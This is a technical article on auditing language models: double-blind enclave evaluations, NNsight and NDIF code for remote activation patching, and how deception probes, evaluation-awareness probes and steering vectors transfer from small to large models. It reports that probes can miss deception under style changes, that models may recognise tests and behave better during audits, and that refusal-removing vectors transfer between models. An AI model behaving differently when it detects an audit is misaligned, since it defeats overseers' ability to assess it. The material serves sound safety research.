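Two years later Google DeepMind put one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested the model without being able to see its weights, using questions that Google couldn't see. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about content that is harmful in the Singaporean context.

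The published accounts don't establish what either evaluator's code ran on beforehand. In a diagram in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the model's owner publishes a "mock interface" that the evaluator uses to draft prompts and code. The paper's written procedure makes this step optional. If the evaluation only sends text to a model and receives text back, the owner can tell the evaluator which standard interface the model uses instead. In that case, the evaluators could have tested their code on almost any chat model, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

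A real chat model is a better stand-in here than a mock that returns a fixed sentence. Suppose a script counts refusals by searching for "I can't help", and the mock always returns those words with a straight apostrophe. The audited model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, but 60 of those refusals use a curly apostrophe. The script misses those 60 and reports a refusal rate of 30%. A few trial runs on any open chat model might show that models phrase and punctuate refusals in many ways. AVERI's staff assessed Gemini's answers themselves, so its results depended less on such code.

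The evaluators saw only Gemini's outputs. The model ran behind Google's own server software, and nobody reports any access to its activations, weights or other internals. Trask, Messing and colleagues publish no scores, so the public can use the evaluation to judge the procedure but not the model's safety.

The secrecy was also less complete than OpenMined's announcement suggests. When a company hides parts of its code from an evaluator, a tool called syft-restrict can check that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But Gemini relied on proprietary functions that weren't in any open library, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or check all of it against a list, a limitation it knew about and accepted. Google's services also signed and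 verified the attestation.

OpenMined states without qualification that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts. This is probably true, since Google had little to gain from cheating in its own showcase. But AVERI had to accept part of this claim on trust, and an evaluator in a contested audit might not want to.

The whole model fit on one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of such cards, a setup they have not yet tried.

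Audits of a model's internals would depend much more on a good mock. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave software, describes a proposal by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors record activations and steer a model inside an enclave. The auditors' code would have to name particular layers and handle arrays of the right size. A mock of patient records can have the right column names and types without revealing anything confidential, but a closed model's layer names and array sizes are part of its architecture. Bucknall and colleagues note that companies often keep the architecture secret for competitive reasons. Even the crudest mock that could run the auditors' code might therefore disclose something the company wants to hide. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggest using NNsight, a library for experiments on model internals, to let researchers propose code without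 learning the full architecture.

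## NNsight and NDIF: from a small local model to a large remote one

NNsight is a free Python library for reading and changing a model's activations while the model runs. A researcher can develop a script using a small model on her laptop, then send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a Northeastern University service that runs large open-weight models for researchers. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes this workflow, in which the same code runs on both the small and large models.

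NDIF is a custodian of models that anyone may download. Researchers need the service only because the models don't fit on their own machines. Its difficulties are therefore technical, and a company with a secret model would face them too.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NNsight and NDIF, first surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. Much stronger open models already existed, but few researchers had the hardware or engineering skills to run them.

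### An experiment stored apart from the model

Researchers used to insert their experiments directly into the code that runs the model, so when a model was spread over many graphics cards, they had to manage the cards as well as the experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues separated the two tasks.

They describe a model as a computation graph, a diagram in which values and operations alternate. Take a toy model that doubles its input and then adds 1. For an input of 3, the graph is:

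3 → double → 6 → add 1 → 7

The experiment is a second, smaller graph, called the intervention graph. A *getter* carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a *setter* carries a value back. If the experiment fetches the 6, adds 10 and returns 16, the model's output is 17 instead of 7. This is a small example of steering. The model's own code doesn't change, and the researcher can save the experiment in a small file or send it to another computer.

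The combined graph can't contain a loop. For example, an experiment can't put a value from layer 10 into layer 3 of the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 3.

In the 2024 version, the researcher wrote her experiment inside a `with model.trace(...)` block. NNsight recorded the operations in the block as a graph and ran it only when the block ended, on her computer or at NDIF if she had added `remote=True`. She had to call `.save()` on every value she wanted to keep.

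NDIF keeps each popular model loaded and combines it with the graphs that users send. In the 2024 design, users can't touch the weights, and the server accepts only operations on an approved list. This lets many people safely share one copy of a model. Garçon, an older internal system at Anthropic, let researchers there run any code on a remote model, but each user needed a separate copy because one person's code could have interfered with another's.

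Sharing mainly saves loading time. On a machine with four high-end graphics cards, NNsight took 6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and a third of a second to run a patching experiment on 32 prompts. Loading time grows almost in proportion to model size, whereas sending an experiment to NDIF adds a roughly constant delay. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF was faster for models with three billion weights or more.

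### How execution works now

The current version of NNsight, 0.8.4, runs the researcher's code alongside the model, whereas earlier versions recorded everything first. When her code accesses a layer's output, it pauses until the model has computed that layer, then continues with the real numbers. She can therefore print a value halfway through, or write an `if` that depends on it.

In return, she has to ask for layers in the order the model computes them. According to NNsight's documentation, reading a layer's output makes her code wait until that output is available. If she asks for layer 10 and then layer 3, the model has already passed layer 3, so the run stops with an error or hangs.

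The change also matters to anyone who might host a confidential model. A custodian can easily check a graph of known operations against a list, but Python code can do almost anything. A custodian who accepts it needs another way to control what it does, such as reading it first or running it in isolation.

### Four checks before the remote run

A laptop is enough to find most of the mistakes in a script written for a large model. The checks below are ordered from the crudest stand-in for the model to the most realistic.

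**The structure without the weights.** Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, but a description of its layers fits in a small file. PyTorch (2023), the library NNsight is built on, has a "meta" device for arrays with a shape but no contents. NNsight builds the model from these arrays unless the researcher tells it to load the weights immediately. She can then print the names of all the layers. If her script uses a name that doesn't exist, or layer 100 of a model with 80, it fails immediately. She doesn't yet know whether the steps of her experiment fit together, because none of them has run.

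NNsight's `scan()` uses fake tensors to work out the shapes of the tensors that a model would produce. A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape is its length in each dimension. For one prompt of ten tokens, a layer of GPT-2 produces a tensor of shape [1, 10, 768], with 768 numbers per token. According to PyTorch's *Fake tensor* (2023), a fake tensor is like a real one "except that it doesn't actually have any data". The 2024 version of NNsight could work out shapes this way while it recorded the graph. In an example from an NDIF policy paper, the researcher's computer simulates a model of a trillion weights without data before the remote run.

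If the researcher tries to insert 768 numbers into a layer that is 8,192 numbers wide, the scan fails. But the scan succeeds if she forgets to name a token and overwrites all ten with the same vector, because PyTorch allows one vector to fill several rows. A correct script can also fail the scan if it contains a line such as `if effect > 0.5`, which can't be evaluated while `effect` has no value.

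The researcher can build a tiny Llama model with two layers, a width of 16 and random weights. nnterp is an add-on that gives the parts of different models the same names, and its manual, *Model Validation & Testing*, offers tests on similar toy models. Every line of her script now runs on real values, including the `if`. The model's predictions are nonsense, like the results from OpenSAFELY's dummy patients.

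But some facts about patching hold for an ordinary transformer whatever its weights are, and she can test her script against them:

- If she patches a run with its own activations, the output must stay the same.
- If she replaces the activations of every token at one layer with those from another prompt of the same length, the output must match that of the other prompt, because everything later in the model depends only on that layer.

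A script that reads from layer 5 and accidentally writes to layer 6 fails the second test. The model's design determines the right answer for this test, whereas an analyst of patient records has to invent an effect to get a similar one.

GPT-2 is a small trained model with 124 million weights that runs on an ordinary laptop. In NNsight's example, it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Because GPT-2 is trained, the researcher can check whether her results make sense, which she can't do with random weights. For example, if she has subtracted two scores in the wrong order, GPT-2 will appear to prefer Warsaw to Paris as the capital of France. A weak result is harder to interpret, because the script may be wrong or GPT-2 may be too small for the task.

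| Mistake in a script for Llama 3.1 70B | First check that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Uses GPT-2's name for the layers | Structure without weights |
| Inserts 768 numbers where 8,192 belong | Scan |
| Reads from layer 5 but writes to layer 6 | Random weights, with the second test above |
| Subtracts two scores in the wrong order | Small trained model |
| Stores remote results in a list on the laptop | None of them |

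The small trained model is the most realistic of the four stand-ins, but it doesn't replace the scan. A script that hardcodes GPT-2's width works on GPT-2, and only a scan of the target model's structure shows that the width is wrong for the target.

### A patching script, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 70B

The script below runs the patching experiment on the capitals of France and Poland, but replaces only the activations for the country's name, at one layer. Then it compares the model's scores for "Paris" and "Warsaw" as the next word.

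```
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
paris = model.tokenizer.encode(" Paris")[0]
warsaw = model.tokenizer.encode(" Warsaw")[0]

with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
    france = model.transformer.h[6].output[:, 3].save()

with model.trace("The capital of Poland is"):
    model.transformer.h[6].output[:, 3] = france
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()

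print(logits[paris] - logits[warsaw])
```

Python counts from zero, so `h[6]` is the seventh layer and position 3 is the fourth token, which is the country.

If the researcher only changes the model name to Llama, the script crashes because Llama's layers are called `model.layers` instead of `transformer.h`. She corrects the layer name and the script runs, but it prints zero. Unlike GPT-2's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, Llama's puts a beginning-of-text marker before every text. The first token of both " Paris" and " Warsaw" is now this marker, so the script subtracts a number from itself.

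Suppose she fixes that too. Because of the marker, position 3 is now the word "of". Llama computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, and the two prompts are identical up to "of", so the script replaces the activations with the same values. She could try all 80 layers, see no effect, and conclude that Llama doesn't store the country the way GPT-2 does.

The next version takes these details from the model and its tokeniser:

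```
import nnsight
from nnsight import TransformersModel

name, remote = "openai-community/gpt2", False
model = TransformersModel(name)
layers = model.transformer.h if "gpt2" in name else model.model.layers
depth = model.config.num_hidden_layers
tok = model.tokenizer

def token_id(word):
    ids = tok.encode(word, add_special_tokens=False)
    assert len(ids) == 1
    return ids[0]

paris, warsaw = token_id(" Paris"), token_id(" Warsaw")

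source = "The capital of France is"
base = "The capital of Poland is"
a, b = tok.encode(source), tok.encode(base)
assert len(a) == len(b)
changed = [i for i in range(len(a)) if a[i] != b[i]]
assert len(changed) == 1
pos = changed[0]

with model.trace(source, remote=remote):
    france = nnsight.save([])
    for i in range(depth):
        france.append(layers[i].output[..., pos, :])

effects = []
for i in range(depth):
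    with model.trace(base, remote=remote):
        layers[i].output[..., pos, :] = france[i]
        logits = model.output.logits[..., -1, :]
        score = (logits[..., paris] - logits[..., warsaw]).save()
    effects.append(score.item())
```

To run it on the large model, she registers for an NDIF key and changes the fourth line to `name, remote = "meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-70B", True`. The script finds the country by looking for the token that differs between the prompts. It stops if the prompts have different lengths or the tokeniser splits a city into several pieces. The script doesn't specify the model's width because it always copies a whole vector.

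| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` |
| Number of layers | 12 | 80 |
| Width | 768 | 8,192 |
| Position of the country | 4th token | 5th token |
| Usual precision | 32 bits | 16 bits |
| Activations of one prompt, all layers | 0.18 MB | 7.9 MB |

The only details still hard-coded in the script are the two names for the layers. nnterp replaces both with `layers_output`, the name it uses in every model it supports. When it loads a model, it also tests whether each layer's output has the expected shape.

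The layer number needs more thought than the name. Layer 6 is halfway through GPT-2 but near the beginning of Llama 70B, so the script tries every layer instead. Even layers at the same relative depth may have different functions in the two models. Individual neurons don't carry over either. The example in which Llama 3.1 8B continues "The truth is the" with "lie" sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16. Llama 70B has neurons with those numbers too, so the code would run, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same function. The script therefore has to rerun the search that found the neurons instead of reusing their numbers.

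Low numerical precision can hide or exaggerate small effects. Llama's weights usually come in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the possible values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the scores for "Paris" and "Warsaw" are both around 20, their difference can only be a multiple of 0.125. A patch that changes this difference by 0.05 may appear to change it by 0.125 or not at all. The same effect is easy to see on GPT-2 with 32-bit numbers. The researcher can average over many pairs of prompts, and she should allow for rounding when she repeats her two tests on the large model.

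She also has to watch how much she saves. The activations of 1,000 prompts at every layer take up about 180 megabytes for GPT-2 and nearly 8 gigabytes for Llama 70B. The script calculates the difference between the two scores inside the block, so NDIF sends back a single number for each patched run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that this is also faster. They compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers share a model and the researcher's own machine makes every change to the activations. The two were about equally fast at ordinary predictions, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it didn't have to send activations back and forth.

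### Code that works locally and fails remotely

The two dots-and-colon expressions in the script, such as `[..., pos, :]`, guard against a problem that David Bau, one of NNsight's creators, reported in *Batch Dimension Inconsistency Between Local and Remote Execution*. A layer's output had the shape [batch, tokens, width] on his own computer but only [tokens, width] on NDIF, where the run had dropped the first dimension, which counts the prompts.

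The missing dimension doesn't always cause a crash. With one prompt of ten tokens, `hidden[0]` selects all ten tokens of the prompt locally but only the first token remotely, and averaging the result gives a believable number in both cases. Starting the index with `...` makes PyTorch count dimensions from the end, which works for both shapes. NNsight's current introduction shows a three-dimensional shape for a local run and no shape for a remote one, so it is safer not to rely on either shape.

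Lists cause a different problem. Many Python programmers would create an empty list at the top of the script and add to it inside the block. This works on a laptop, where everything runs in the same program. In a remote run, NDIF's computer runs the block and fills its own copy of the list, while the one on the laptop stays empty. Looping over an empty list raises no error, so the script can finish without any results. The safe way is to create the list inside the block and mark it for saving, as NNsight's examples do and as the script above does with `france`.

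The two computers may also have different versions of the same packages. In older versions of the library that supplies the models, a GPT-2 layer returned a tuple, and researchers wrote `output[0]` to get the activations. The layer now returns the activations directly, so `output[0]` selects only the first prompt's activations. If the laptop has the old version and the server the new one, a script that processes 32 prompts correctly on the laptop will silently drop 31 of them at NDIF. A pull request to NNsight's repository adds a `compare()` function, which lists the differences between the local and remote packages. nnterp gives a warning if nobody has run its tests on the installed versions.

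Other differences depend on how the server has loaded the model. To read attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on the others, a researcher using nnterp has to load the model with a slower method of calculating attention, because the faster methods don't expose the patterns. She can choose that method on her laptop, but on a shared server the model is already loaded. Add-on tools also have to handle such differences. For example, lmprobe, a tool for training probes, checks whether NDIF has returned an ordinary tensor or one wrapped in another object.

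The four local checks all run on one computer, so they can't reveal these mistakes. The researcher can guard against them by changing one thing at a time. She can first run her finished script on Llama 3.1 8B at NDIF and compare the result with a run of the same model on her own graphics card. Any large difference must then come from the remote system. She can then move to the 70B model. If she doesn't have a suitable card, she can do the same comparison with GPT-2 on her own server, because NDIF publishes its server software. Analysts of confidential records can rarely test the custodian's system separately from the custodian's data.

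### Which models outsiders can use

In mid-2026 NDIF listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 (671 billion weights) as "warm". NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds that researchers can have other open models loaded on demand, including versions saved partway through training. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, the service is free, but users need an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States. Anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware.

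The four models on that list date from July 2024 and January 2025. They are far larger than most university groups can run, but much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

No public service appears to let outsiders run such code on a closed frontier model. The evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite saw only its answers, and as of September 2026 companies had not yet decided how much access embedded evaluators would get.

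Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to host their closed models in the same way, which they say is possible without giving up the weights. Garçon is evidence that this is technically feasible, since it let Anthropic's researchers inspect large models on a remote cluster. But those researchers were employees, and Anthropic didn't have to hide the models' design from them.

### What a closed architecture withholds

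Analysts can write working code from the column names of a hospital dataset, which reveal nothing about a patient. The equivalent list for a closed model, with the names, number and sizes of its layers, would reveal a good deal about the model. In a standard transformer of width *d*, each layer has about *4d²* weights for attention and *8d²* for the rest of its calculation. With *L* layers, the total is roughly

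*12 × L × d²*

For GPT-2 this gives 12 × 12 × 768², or 85 million. Most of the other 39 million weights are in the table that turns tokens into vectors. For Llama 3.1 70B it gives 64 billion, close to the true figure even though Llama's layers are built slightly differently. So anyone who learns a closed model's width and number of layers can estimate its size, unless it has an unusual design. For example, the formula would greatly underestimate the size of models in which each layer contains many alternative blocks and uses only a few for each token.

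An auditor could learn the model's width and depth without the list. The length of a saved vector from any layer equals the width, and the script above returns one score per layer, so counting the scores gives the depth. Output checkers at an AI company would have to look for such clues, just as the Census Bureau looks for groups of fewer than ten people.

The four local checks would also be harder to arrange, because the first two need the target's real structure and the company would have to run them for the auditor. Error messages would be a problem, as on the Urban Institute's tax server, because a message such as "expected 8192, got 768" reveals the target's width.

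For the third check, the company could publish a tiny model with random weights and the same kinds of layers as the real one, but a false depth and width. This would be the closest thing to a table of dummy data. It would hide the real model's size but reveal how its parts fit together, which the company may most want to protect.

A fourth possibility is to give auditors a generic interface. Their code could request "the layer at 60% of the depth" and receive a vector of unspecified length, much as nnterp lets one script handle many open models. The auditors could then develop everything on Llama, and the company's engineers would connect the interface to the real model. This is probably the most promising option for probes and steering, which need little more than a vector from each layer. It wouldn't support experiments on particular attention heads or neurons unless the company revealed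 more.

The auditors would also have to trust that the interface was connected in the right place. nnterp warns users that a model might still modify the attention values after nnterp reads them, and explains how to display the model's source code to check. The auditors couldn't do that with a closed model. If the company's engineers connected the interface in the wrong place, the auditors' code would still run normally and return vectors of the right length, and a probe that found nothing in them would look like good news about the model.

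## Which findings on small models hold on larger ones

A researcher who moves from a small model to a large one would like to keep her code, its settings and her finding. The code usually needs only a few changes, as with the patching script for GPT-2 and Llama. The settings include which layer to read, how strongly to steer, and how high a probe's score must be to raise an alarm. The finding is her conclusion, for example that a probe can recognise deception.

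Much of what researchers know about the inside of language models comes from small ones. In a survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, most of the later papers studied only weak models. The survey drew on a review from 2024, so its count is out of date. At first, researchers also had few capable open models to choose from.

Recent papers use larger models, but not very large ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of tools that split activations into features, lists eleven open models with 1 to 27 billion weights. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, took its baselines from four models, ranging in size from GPT-2 to a model with 8 billion weights. It warns that GPT-2 may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

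### Layer, strength and threshold

Three studies looked for the layer at which a probe works best in several sizes of the same model family. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes to recognise deceptive answers. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked for signs that a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, predicted unsafe tool calls, in which a model uses another program to do something harmful, such as rejecting job applicants from poor neighbourhoods.

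The table gives the best layer as a percentage of the model's depth, so 50% is the middle layer.

| Study | Models | Best layer in the smaller model | Best layer in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | 97% | 44% |
| Manek | Qwen 2.5, 3B and 32B | 97% | 3% |
| Manek | Gemma 2, 2B and 27B | 89% | 30% |
| Bonás and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 84% | 99% |
| Bonás and colleagues | Ministral 3, 8B and 14B | 65% | 53% |
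| Bonás and colleagues | Qwen 3.5, 9B and 27B | 59% | 64% |

A researcher who copied the best layer from the small model, even as a percentage of depth, would have missed the larger model's best layer in every row. How much worse her results would be depends on how much the layers differ in performance. On Kumar's simplest data, many layers work almost equally well, so which one ranks first is partly chance. When Kumar resampled the data for Gemma 3 27B, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from 15% to 98% of the depth.

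The largest shift in the table may not concern awareness of tests. In Qwen 2.5 14B, Manek's probe worked best at the first of 48 layers. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step, where a model combines information from different words, so the activations recorded for a word at the first layer depend on that word alone. Because Manek built the probe from the activations of an answer letter, A or B, the probe at that layer could reflect only how often each letter was the answer. It still separated test questions from ordinary ones fairly well, probably because the two kinds of text use different words. The apparent move to early layers could therefore be partly a result of the method.

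A steering strength is hard to copy because activations can be ten times larger in one model than in another. If typical activations have a length of 20 in the small model and 200 in the large one, a vector of length 10 is a hard push in the first and a nudge in the second. Bonás and colleagues therefore replace *h* with

*h + aσd*

Here *d* is a direction of length 1, *σ* measures the size of activations at that layer, and *a* is the strength. Expressing the strength in units of *σ* helped in one family. To reduce unsafe calls, they chose a strength of 4 for both Llama models, but 0.25 for the smaller Ministral model and 1 for the larger one.

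The threshold of a probe can fail without any warning in the usual score. Researchers mostly report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In these invented results, the AUROC is 1 for both models:

| Model | Scores of honest answers | Scores of deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
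| Small | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Large | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.80 to 0.95 |

A threshold of 0.5 works perfectly on the small model but flags every honest answer from the large one, so the researcher has to set it again using honest answers from the large model.

She can also choose settings whose exact values matter less. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses several layers instead of looking for a single best one. Its larger probes read six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and its simplest ones average the results from many layers. The paper reports that its settings are robust across models. Reading six layers instead of one gives a probe more parameters to fit, but makes it less likely to miss the signal altogether.

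### Deception probes from one to 27 billion weights

Gemma 3 is a good family for such comparisons because its four main sizes share nearly the same design. Kumar instructed each model to answer factual questions truthfully or to lie, and collected 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers from each. Kumar then trained a linear probe on the activations at the last word of the answer.

Kumar then stress-tested the probe by making the model answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a robot's or a child's, leaving the probe unchanged. Kumar also tried the probes on other kinds of deception. In one test, Kumar trained the probe on lies told in role-play and applied it to answers that contradicted what the model seemed to believe. The table gives AUROC for each.

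| Model | Plain answers | Average over eight styles | Role-play probe on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.797 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.854 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.222 |

The smallest model would have been enough to establish the finding in the first column. The last column is the most worrying. On the 4B model, a researcher would conclude that a probe trained on role-play also recognises contradicted beliefs. On the 27B model, the same kind of probe scores far below 0.5, so it tends to give honest answers the higher scores. An auditor who relied on the small model's result would therefore tend to flag honest answers as deceptive. Kumar tested whether the choice of layer explained such failures at the two larger sizes, but retraining at the layer best suited to the new kind of deception didn't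 help on average.

The stress test seems to show that probes become more fragile as models grow. Kumar attributes this to how well the models follow instructions. The 1B model is bad at talking like a pirate, so its activations change less than those of the 27B model, which does it well. The test therefore runs on the small model but barely tests the probe, so the probe's weakness doesn't show. Similarly, OpenSAFELY's dummy patients never change practice, so running code on them doesn't reveal a mistake about leaving dates.

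Kumar then retrained the probes on plain answers plus answers in four of the styles. The probes scored 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B on the four styles they had never seen. Kumar concludes that the large model's probe was fragile only because its training data was narrow.

The change of layer seems to have mattered at least as much as the extra training data. Kumar read layer 27 of the large model in the first experiment and layer 34 in the second. The old probe, trained only on plain answers, averaged 0.485 over the eight styles at layer 27 and about 0.92 at layer 34. Moving the probe seven layers therefore recovered most of what it had lost, and the extra training data added the rest. The two layers scored almost equally well on plain answers, so nobody could have known from those scores that layer 34 would do so much better on the eight styles. Because the choice of layer can make this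 much difference, researchers can't safely attribute a change between two sizes of model to size until they have tried several layers in each.

Training on more varied answers raised the score on unseen styles by about 0.06 for both the 4B and 27B models. A researcher could have developed this remedy on the smaller model and expected about the same benefit on the larger one.

It is less clear that these probes detect lying. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite instructions to lie. The probe scored these as highly as the real lies at both model sizes Kumar checked. It may have learned to recognise an instruction to lie, or an intention that the model failed to carry out. This flaw in the method was already visible on the 4B model, so the small model was useful for finding it. Neither model's results can show how the probe would score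 a lie that nobody had asked for.

### Steering with a vector from a smaller model

A steering vector from Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers and Gemma 2 9B needs 3,584, so a researcher can't simply copy it. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, built a translator between the two models. They ran both models on the same ten million tokens of ordinary text and recorded the activations at one layer of each. Then they fitted a matrix *A* and a constant vector *p* so that

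*large activation ≈ A × (small activation) + p*

If we translate the two averages behind a steering vector, *m₁* with the trait and *m₂* without it, and then subtract, the constant cancels:

*(A m₁ + p) − (A m₂ + p) = A(m₁ − m₂)*

So the matrix alone should translate the vector, but Bello and colleagues also add *p* to the translated vector. Bonás and colleagues leave it out.

The translated vectors steered the larger model. When the researchers translated a feature for dogs from the 2B model and added it to the 9B model, the 9B model continued a passage about religion with dog-catchers and fleas. On multiple-choice tasks, translated vectors changed the larger model's preferences in much the same way as vectors fitted on it directly. Vectors that made the models stop refusing requests also transferred, though each average in that test is based on only 15 responses.

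*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar results for Llama 3. Vectors from the 1B and 3B models mostly had the same effect on the 8B model as its own vectors. According to the paper, this requires the two models to arrange the vectors for their output words in a similar way. But Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and others, who worked on the same problem at the same time, got mixed or negative results from linear translation and mainly used a more flexible kind.

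Bonás and colleagues tested the method on a safety problem and across a larger size gap. They estimated a direction associated with unsafe tool calls in a small model and translated it with a map fitted only on harmless requests. They then subtracted the translated direction from the larger model's activations. They compared 800 responses with and without steering for each model, covering 40 scenarios in five languages.

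| Larger model | Source of the direction | Change in unsafe calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | Ministral 3 8B | −7.65 percentage points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | −35.15 percentage points |

The models' ability to use tools for legitimate tasks hardly changed. The size of the reduction in unsafe calls is uncertain, because other language models judged which calls were unsafe and no human checked their labels. For Llama 70B, the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge.

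It's also unclear how much of the effect depends on what the small model contributed. Random directions of the same strength changed the larger models' behaviour by less than two points, so not every direction works. But Bonás and colleagues also steered the models towards unsafe calls, to see whether the direction works both ways. In Llama 70B, a direction computed from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the real one, 46.5 points against 27.5. A shuffled direction contains no information about which requests led to unsafe calls, so some of the effect in that model must come from a general disturbance along directions that its activations often take.

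Translation still requires work on the large model. Fitting the map means running the model on thousands or millions of words, and Bonás and colleagues also chose the layer and strength by testing it. A researcher who can do this could often estimate the direction on the large model itself, and translated directions had no consistent advantage over ones estimated that way in their experiments. Translation is most useful when the large model misbehaves too rarely to supply examples. It could also suit an audit in which the company will run harmless text through its model but doesn't want outsiders to collect harmful responses from it.

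### Features and circuits

Directions that a researcher chooses in advance, such as one for deception, cover only what she thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds features without anyone specifying them first. It is a small extra network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Another language model, or less often a person, then labels each direction based on the texts on which it is active, for example "mentions of dogs".

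Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 supplies such autoencoders for Gemma 3 in several sizes, so researchers can repeat an analysis on a larger model without training new autoencoders. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) went from a large model to smaller ones. It examined how well the labels hold when a text changes language, script or wording, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, for which each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 10 to 20 active at a time. The researchers then repeated the core analysis on the 1B and 12B models, and their breakdown of these influences held at all three sizes. For this question, a model that fits on a laptop would therefore have led to the same main result. The general pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different design and different autoencoders.

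A finding about features in general can hold on a larger model even when the individual features don't correspond. Feature numbers, like neuron numbers, don't carry over between models, because training puts the dictionary in an arbitrary order. A researcher who wants to follow one feature across sizes has to match it to a feature in the other model by comparing the texts on which each is active.

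Bello and colleagues offer some evidence of a closer match, but it is weak. They took the dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, each with 16,384 directions, and fitted a linear map from one to the other in their existing order. The remaining error had a total size of about 114, which they call small. If every direction has length 1, as is usual, the total size of the 2B dictionary is √16,384 = 128. The map has 3,584 free numbers for each column of 16,384 values, so it would explain about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the variation even if the two dictionaries had nothing in common. That would leave an error of

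*128 × √(1 − 0.22) ≈ 113*

The observed error of 114 is therefore about what two unrelated dictionaries would give. Bello and colleagues found a larger error for random matrices, but that could be because those matrices contained larger numbers. Their case for shared representations therefore depends on the steering experiments.

A circuit is the set of model parts that together perform a task. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested standard techniques for studying circuits on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, when most work on circuits used models the size of GPT-2. The task was to give the letter of a known answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and two other standard techniques still worked, and identified a small group of parts that produce the letter.

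The researchers had less success explaining those parts. Some attention heads, the units that move information between words, seemed to represent a letter's place in a list, so that B meant "second item". This explanation fitted the usual labels A to D, but when the researchers replaced them with random labels, it explained only part of what the heads did. So the techniques worked on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2, but finding the parts didn't guarantee a complete explanation of them.

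The design of a model's attention heads may be a better guide than its size to whether its circuits resemble those in another model. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models and found that attention head design predicted the shape of a circuit better than the number of weights did. In older models such as GPT-2, every head computes its own version of the information it passes on. In many newer ones, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, groups of heads share one version. In the models with sharing, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and stayed the same across inputs, while in the others they were spread out and varied with the input.

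Six models is a small sample, and models with different attention designs often also differ in age and training data. Still, the result suggests choosing a proxy with the same kind of attention as the target, even if a more familiar model is available. Someone who develops a circuit analysis on GPT-2 may spend weeks on methods for scattered circuits and then not need those methods on Llama 70B.

### When the small model has nothing to detect

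Some behaviours hardly occur in a small model. Kumar cites an earlier study by Boxo and colleagues in which deception probes did little better than guessing on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.8 to 0.9 on models with 7 to 14 billion. A researcher with only the smallest model might have concluded that her probe was broken. Kumar's own probes worked on Gemma 3 1B, so the minimum size depends on the task and the data as well as the model.

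A model that can recognise a test could behave better during an audit. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion weights and found that this ability grows with size along a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in size multiplies the measure of the ability by the same factor. A researcher could therefore predict a large model's measure from those of several small ones.

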